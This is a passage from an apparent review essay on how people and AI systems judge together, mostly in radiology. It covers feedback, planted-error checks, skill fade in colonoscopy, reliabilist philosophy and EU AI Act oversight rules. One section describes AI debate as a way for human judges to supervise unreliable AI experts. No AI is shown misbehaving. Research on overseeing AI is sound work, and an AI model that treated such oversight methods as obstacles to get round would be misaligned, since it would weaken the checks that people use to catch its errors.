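In Behzad and colleagues' experiment on predicting incomes, people alone were right 78% of the time and the AI alone 80%. Seeing the AI's answers made little difference to people's accuracy, which was 79%. People did slightly better than either alone when they also saw how confident the AI was (82.5%) or how accurate it had been for similar people (81.5%).

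The improvement depends on the warnings being good. Behzad and colleagues chose cases so that the figure on the screen was misleadingly high for half of the AI's mistakes. In those cases, people who saw the figure followed the AI more often than people who didn't. Seeing the figure also didn't make people more confident that they knew how the AI worked. A radiologist who learns that the software often fails on dense tissue knows when to look harder, but she still needs her own understanding of tumours to see what it missed. The hospital would also have to collect a new record of mistakes after each software update.

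### Learning from outcomes

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (December 2025, updated August 2026) reanalyses Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. It compares results with and without feedback, meaning that participants were told the right answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback.

| Set-up | Joint judgement compared with the better party alone (*g*) | 95% interval |
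|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The researchers suggest that people can use explanations well once feedback has shown them when the AI is reliable. This is plausible, but only 24 of the 370 results involve both explanations and feedback, and the interval for their combined effect includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. The analysis also covers only accuracy. In three studies with more detailed data, people learned over time to side with the AI when its judgement was better than theirs and they had some way to tell. They could do this without understanding the cases any better.

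Gajos and Mamykina's experiments offer some randomised evidence on understanding. People who worked without AI improved by 0.32 to 0.35 on the later question when they were told whether they were right and why, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 when they were told only whether they were right. The explanation accounted for the larger improvement, although people received it after answering and it didn't come from an AI.

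Feedback is much harder to provide in a hospital than in a laboratory. The radiologist might learn a biopsy result within days, but if she and the AI both call a scan clear, she may not find out that they missed a cancer until it surfaces a year later. She would therefore learn more about her false alarms than about the tumours she overlooked. Rewards made people answering film questions in the laboratory ask the AI less often, but they would also be hard to use in a hospital, which can't pay for each correct diagnosis when it doesn't yet know which ones are correct.

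### Two AIs before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. They hoped that defending a false claim would be harder than exposing it, so that a person could judge arguments she couldn't have produced herself.

Julian Michael and colleagues tested the idea with human debaters in "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" (2023). The judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) then used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% when they answered with no help.

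Debate doesn't always work. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written arguments for opposing answers didn't help people answer difficult reading comprehension questions. The later experiments allowed longer exchanges and let judges see which quotations were genuine. A radiologist could check a debater's claim that a mass has grown, but if the debaters disagreed about whether its texture looked malignant, she would have nothing like a verified quotation to rely on.

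The experiments measured the judges' accuracy, but a judge can pick the right side without understanding the story, for example because the other debater was caught misquoting. Testing her understanding would mean asking her afterwards about a different passage or a changed version of the story. Even so, two debaters would have given every analyst in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial the case for both options, which neither a single agent nor a devil's advocate does.

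### Why the remedies conflict

A radiologist who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's judges independently, so her agreement with the AI is real evidence, but she then has a reason to defend her answer. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more afterwards, even though reversing had improved their results. The veterinary radiologists who kept 95% of their answers that conflicted with the AI's were independent of it, and so missed many of its corrections.

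Withholding the AI's recommendation creates a similar conflict between the interests of current and future patients. It may help the radiologist learn, but she will sometimes miss a diagnosis that the AI had right. A teaching hospital could withhold recommendations on old scans, where a mistake harms nobody, and show them on new ones.

The radiologist might be able to record her first answer without feeling bound by it if she also notes how sure she is and what would change her mind. A later revision would then follow from her own reasoning instead of contradicting it. Alternatively, a colleague who has no answer to defend could decide about a disputed scan. Neither suggestion comes from the experiments above.

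### One procedure, from first reading to planted error

Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram with the software switched off. She sees a small mass and records "probably harmless, check again in six months", because its edge is smooth and it looks the same as last year. She adds that growth would change her mind.

The software now shows its evidence without a recommendation. The smooth edge counts against cancer, but the mass measured 8 mm two years ago, 10 mm last year and 12 mm now. The radiologist measures it herself on all three scans and gets the same figures. She had compared only the last two scans, where the change was easy to miss. She changes her answer to "biopsy" and writes down why. The software shows its recommendation, which is also a biopsy, only after she has done this. If the two answers had still differed, a second radiologist would have read the scan without seeing either.

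The hospital picks a few cases each week for an unaided explanation, and this is one of them. With the software closed, she tells a colleague why this mass needs a biopsy and a similar one in the other breast does not. The colleague adds a changed-case test by asking what she would have done if the first mass had stayed at 8 mm.

Later that week, her list includes an old scan with a false statement in the software's evidence, such as a measurement copied from the wrong year. She knows such scans exist but not which ones they are. The hospital tells her afterwards whether she caught the error.

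| Step | What experiments support | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Record a first reading | People copied the AI less and took no longer, but rarely revised (Fogliato and colleagues) | Noting in advance what would change her mind |
| See evidence before the recommendation | People learned from a reason without an answer (Gajos and Mamykina); results on accuracy conflict (Le and colleagues, Kornowicz) | Revealing the recommendation afterwards |
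| Reconcile the two | Little direct evidence, though hospitals already use a third reader when two radiologists disagree | Writing down the reason for each change; a second reader who has seen neither answer |
| Explain without the AI | Trying to explain can reduce overconfidence (Rozenblit and Keil, and Chromik and colleagues' supervised group) | That it improves later diagnoses |
| Look for planted errors | Experimenters have used them to measure how often people catch mistakes | That regular tests keep radiologists alert |

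These experiments tested the steps separately, mostly with volunteers, so the whole procedure could work better or worse than its parts. It would also make her work take about 10% longer if she reads 100 scans at three minutes each, spends two extra minutes on each of ten disagreements, gives two three-minute explanations and reads one old scan. Turchi and colleagues warn that people are slow to adopt systems that require them to reorganise their work completely, so a hospital might begin with the recorded first reading, which added no time to the veterinary radiologists' work.

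Airport security offers a precedent for the last step: software inserts images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags, and tells the screener afterwards. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. One planted error in 100 scans may therefore be too few to keep a radiologist alert. The hospital could still use the planted errors to estimate what share she catches, but slowly. If she caught 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and at one planted error a week the hospital would need almost five months to get even that estimate.

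## If a joint judgement is reliable, does it matter whether anyone understands it?

Planted errors and unaided explanations take up a radiologist's time, and a hospital might ask why it should use them if its reports are already right. Suppose a radiologist and an AI have together been right on 97% of scans for five years, although she often can't say why. Some philosophers think this record is reason enough to believe the next report, while others think somebody should also understand the report.

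### The case for reliability

The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. He compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, one good cup makes it more likely that the next will be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

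Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which can involve more steps than anyone could ever check. If scientists could trust a result only after checking every step, they could trust very few simulations. According to *computational reliabilism*, they may believe the result if the simulation is reliable, and they can look for evidence of that from outside:

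- tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- agreement between models built in different ways, such as two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy;
- a history of successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself.

Durán and Formanek's view is stricter than Goldman's in one way. Goldman doesn't require people to have any reason to think the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect a scientist who relies on a test to say why the test is a good one. They admit they don't know where this chain of reasons ends. Their view still requires somebody to understand the evidence that the simulation works, even if nobody follows its steps.

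*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the argument to algorithms in general and adds that seeing inside an algorithm can mislead people. In its example, an algorithm labels suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Someone who could see how it reached a label might feel entitled to believe that label, even though examining the algorithm's methods and record would show the algorithm to be unreliable.

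The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that hospitals should test an AI's accuracy at a specific task and use it only for that task, and that choosing a less accurate system because people can explain it would lead to more deaths.

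This is a strong argument against requiring doctors to understand the software, but a weaker argument that nobody needs to understand the patient's case. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows what the illness looks like, which doses are toxic and when to stop. A radiologist who accepts every alert may have no comparable knowledge of the lesion. Unlike lithium, the software can also change overnight when its vendor updates it.

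The most accurate AI may not produce the most accurate joint judgements. Suppose one AI is right on 92 scans out of 100, and radiologists catch 10% of its mistakes. Another is right on only 90, but its measurements are easy to check, so radiologists catch 40% of its mistakes. If they never overturn a correct answer, their reports will be right on an average of 92.8 scans with the first AI and 94 with the second. Explanations often don't help people catch an AI's mistakes, so a hospital would have to test both systems with its own staff.

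### Judging the pair by its record

Ferrario and colleagues apply computational reliabilism to a person and an AI working together. They argue that a patient has good reason to believe a joint report if it comes from a reliable way of working, and that past complementarity is evidence of this reliability. They imagine a student, Jack, who uses a language model for his mathematics exercises. He checks its steps against his textbook and corrects its mistakes, and using the model sometimes reveals his own. This record gives his classmate Lloyd some reason to accept Jack's answers, even if Lloyd couldn't work through them himself.

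However, they don't think complementarity should be the standard for a good human-AI team. If an AI never made mistakes, a person who always copied it would be perfectly reliable without achieving complementarity.

Complementarity only compares the pair's past performance with that of each member alone. It doesn't show whether their reports are good enough, and a radiologist can't use it to decide whether to believe the AI about the scan in front of her. A figure from last year may no longer apply if the vendor has updated the software or she has changed how she uses it. To calculate a new figure, the hospital has to record her own answer, the AI's answer and the final answer for each scan.

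An overall gain can hide a loss for some patients. Suppose that 1,000 women have mammograms and 100 of them have dense breast tissue. Working alone, the radiologist and the AI are each right for 80% of the women in each group. Together they are right for 90% of the 900 women without dense tissue, but for only 60% of the other 100. The total rises from 800 correct reports to 870, so the pair achieves complementarity, but the women with dense tissue would be better off with either the radiologist or the AI alone.

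Finally, complementarity ignores cost. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting it:

net gain = reduction in errors − λ × cost

The reduction in errors is relative to the better party working alone, and λ converts the resources used, such as staff time, into an equivalent number of errors. If a hospital would spend up to 60 minutes of staff time to prevent one error, λ is 1/60 of an error per minute. Preventing two errors with 90 minutes of staff time then gives a net gain of 2 − 90/60 = 0.5. If it takes 150 minutes, the net gain is −0.5, and the hospital would do better to spend the time elsewhere.

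They therefore treat complementarity as one piece of evidence among several. A hospital should also ask whether anyone has tested the system on patients like its own, whether staff know how it tends to fail, and who checks it after an update. They advise regulators against requiring complementarity by law, because developers would then aim for that figure and neglect the rest.

### When conditions change

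A patient can't check a report herself, so a good track record may be all she can use to decide whether to believe it. The hospital has to decide whether that record still applies.

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a program that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and was much less accurate than Epic had reported. The hospital had already switched it off in April 2020. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explain that the covid pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the program was raising false alarms.

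Wong and colleagues discovered how much the program missed by comparing its warnings with what happened to the patients. They didn't need to understand the program to do this, and it is the kind of test that computational reliabilists recommend. The pandemic is a better example of what understanding adds. A doctor who knew why fever is usually a sign of bacterial infection could predict, without waiting for the figures, that the warnings would become less useful once the wards filled with feverish covid patients.

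The figures can take a long time to collect when the condition is rare. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 mammograms a year, of which 60 show cancer, and an update to its AI lowers the share of these cancers that the hospital finds from 90% to 80%. The hospital will miss 12 cancers a year instead of six, and may not learn about many of them until a year or more later.

### Noticing the exceptional case

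Even without any such change, a pair that is right on 97% of scans still gets 3% wrong, and understanding could help someone recognise those errors. Rich Caruana and colleagues gave a well-known example in 2015. A program trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew this was because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care improved their chances of survival. If a hospital had used the program to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died.

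London replies that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for another purpose, and hospitals can prevent this by using a program only for decisions they have tested it on. He is right about the prediction, but someone had to know why the patients with asthma had survived in order to recognize that sending patients home was a different purpose.

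A person may not be able to watch an AI all day and catch its rare mistakes. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories and cockpits, cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Managers sometimes made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also saw a deeper problem. Companies install an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, so she called asking the operator to check those decisions "an impossible task".

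The evidence from medicine is less discouraging, at least for experts who examine each case themselves. The endoscopists studied by Reverberi and colleagues were usually right when they overrode their AI, but the radiologists in the knee study were more often wrong. An expert's understanding protects patients from exceptional mistakes only if the expert can also tell when to use it.

### Reasons that people can contest

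A patient may want more than a correct diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems surpass doctors, doctors will have a duty, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with the AI's. They see a problem for patient-centred care if the doctor can't understand how the AI reached its verdict. A woman deciding between surgery and waiting, for instance, may want to know what makes her lump suspicious and how sure anyone can be. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) defends computational reliabilism in medicine, but accepts that reliable results don't settle questions about responsibility and patients' autonomy.

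The argument is stronger when a decision goes against someone. The school district in Houston, Texas, used secret software to score its teachers, and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' lawsuit to continue because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Even if such software were right about 95% of teachers, a teacher with a low score couldn't tell from that figure whether she was one of the other 5%.

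Someone who thinks reliability is enough could offer her a second, independent assessment, which might well correct the mistake without anyone understanding the first one. But it wouldn't help her object that the software measures the wrong thing, or work out what to do better next year. Experiments could show whether reasons help people overturn wrong decisions, though not whether she is owed them. But studies of AI explanations have mostly tested decision-makers rather than the people affected by their decisions.

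### Do skills fade?

Bainbridge also warned that automation takes away the practice that operators need. They take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual, but their skills deteriorate while the machine does the work. Their knowledge fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. She noted a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills.

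In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This result is worrying for radiologists, whose work consists mostly of mental tasks.

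The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

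| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

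The study can't show that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or the doctors may have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the time of year could have affected the detection rate. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to drop anyway.

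The last row of the table is also hard to interpret. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before they started using it. The AI may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before (an average of 0.062 before and 0.063 after, with the AI off). So there was no sign that they were missing more of these, though advanced adenomas were too rare to rule it out.

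Another study, however, found no decline in doctors' detection rates when they worked without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes how Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using data from more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, while the others stayed about the same. The researchers included developers of the AI, so an independent team should repeat the study. The editorial suggests that the Polish decline mainly affected less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in the Polish study were experienced.

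AI may do beginners more harm, because they have not yet learned the skill, but it may also help them learn it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors, too few to settle the matter.

A fall in detection might not be a loss of skill. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who work with AI practise spotting growths less and attend more to other tasks, such as examining the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about each growth. They argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń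 and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

None of these colonoscopy studies measured understanding. A doctor could become slower to spot an adenoma but still explain why it is dangerous. Bainbridge's remedy covers both abilities. She recommended that operators who can't run the plant by hand for part of each shift practise on a simulator, including on faults they haven't seen before. She added that the most successful automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

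### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs that it is failing, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

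These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In the Act's original 2024 text, those products include medical devices.

Article 14 is mainly about understanding the AI, not the case. A radiologist might satisfy most of it by knowing that the software often fails on dense tissue, even if she couldn't explain why a particular lesion is suspicious. Article 26 requires competence, which may imply that she should be able to explain this, but the Act doesn't specify how much she must understand. For some of the listed uses, Article 86 also gives people seriously affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. Such an explanation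 would have helped the Houston teachers more than a figure for the software's accuracy.

Knowing about automation bias only partly protects people from it. Skitka's students who were warned about it followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid, but missed just as many events that the aid didn't report.

Ben Green made a broader objection in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they depend on people judging an algorithm's output and correcting its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Such rules may even do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting the agency that bought it blame the employee who was supposed to catch its errors. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works,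 before the public reviews the plan.

One reply is that people's ability to oversee an AI varies greatly with circumstances. Reverberi and colleagues' endoscopists oversaw it well, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they had rewards and feedback. Article 14 also requires developers to make effective oversight possible, so a person's signature is not enough. In 2023, the legal scholar Johann Laux accepted that overseers are often unreliable, but concluded that institutions should plan for their failures, much as democracies place checks on officials without abolishing their offices. He also found that the Act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective.

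This reply answers the claim that people can't oversee AI, but not Green's demand for evidence. A hospital could meet that demand by planting errors and counting how many its radiologists catch and how many correct answers they overturn. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test.
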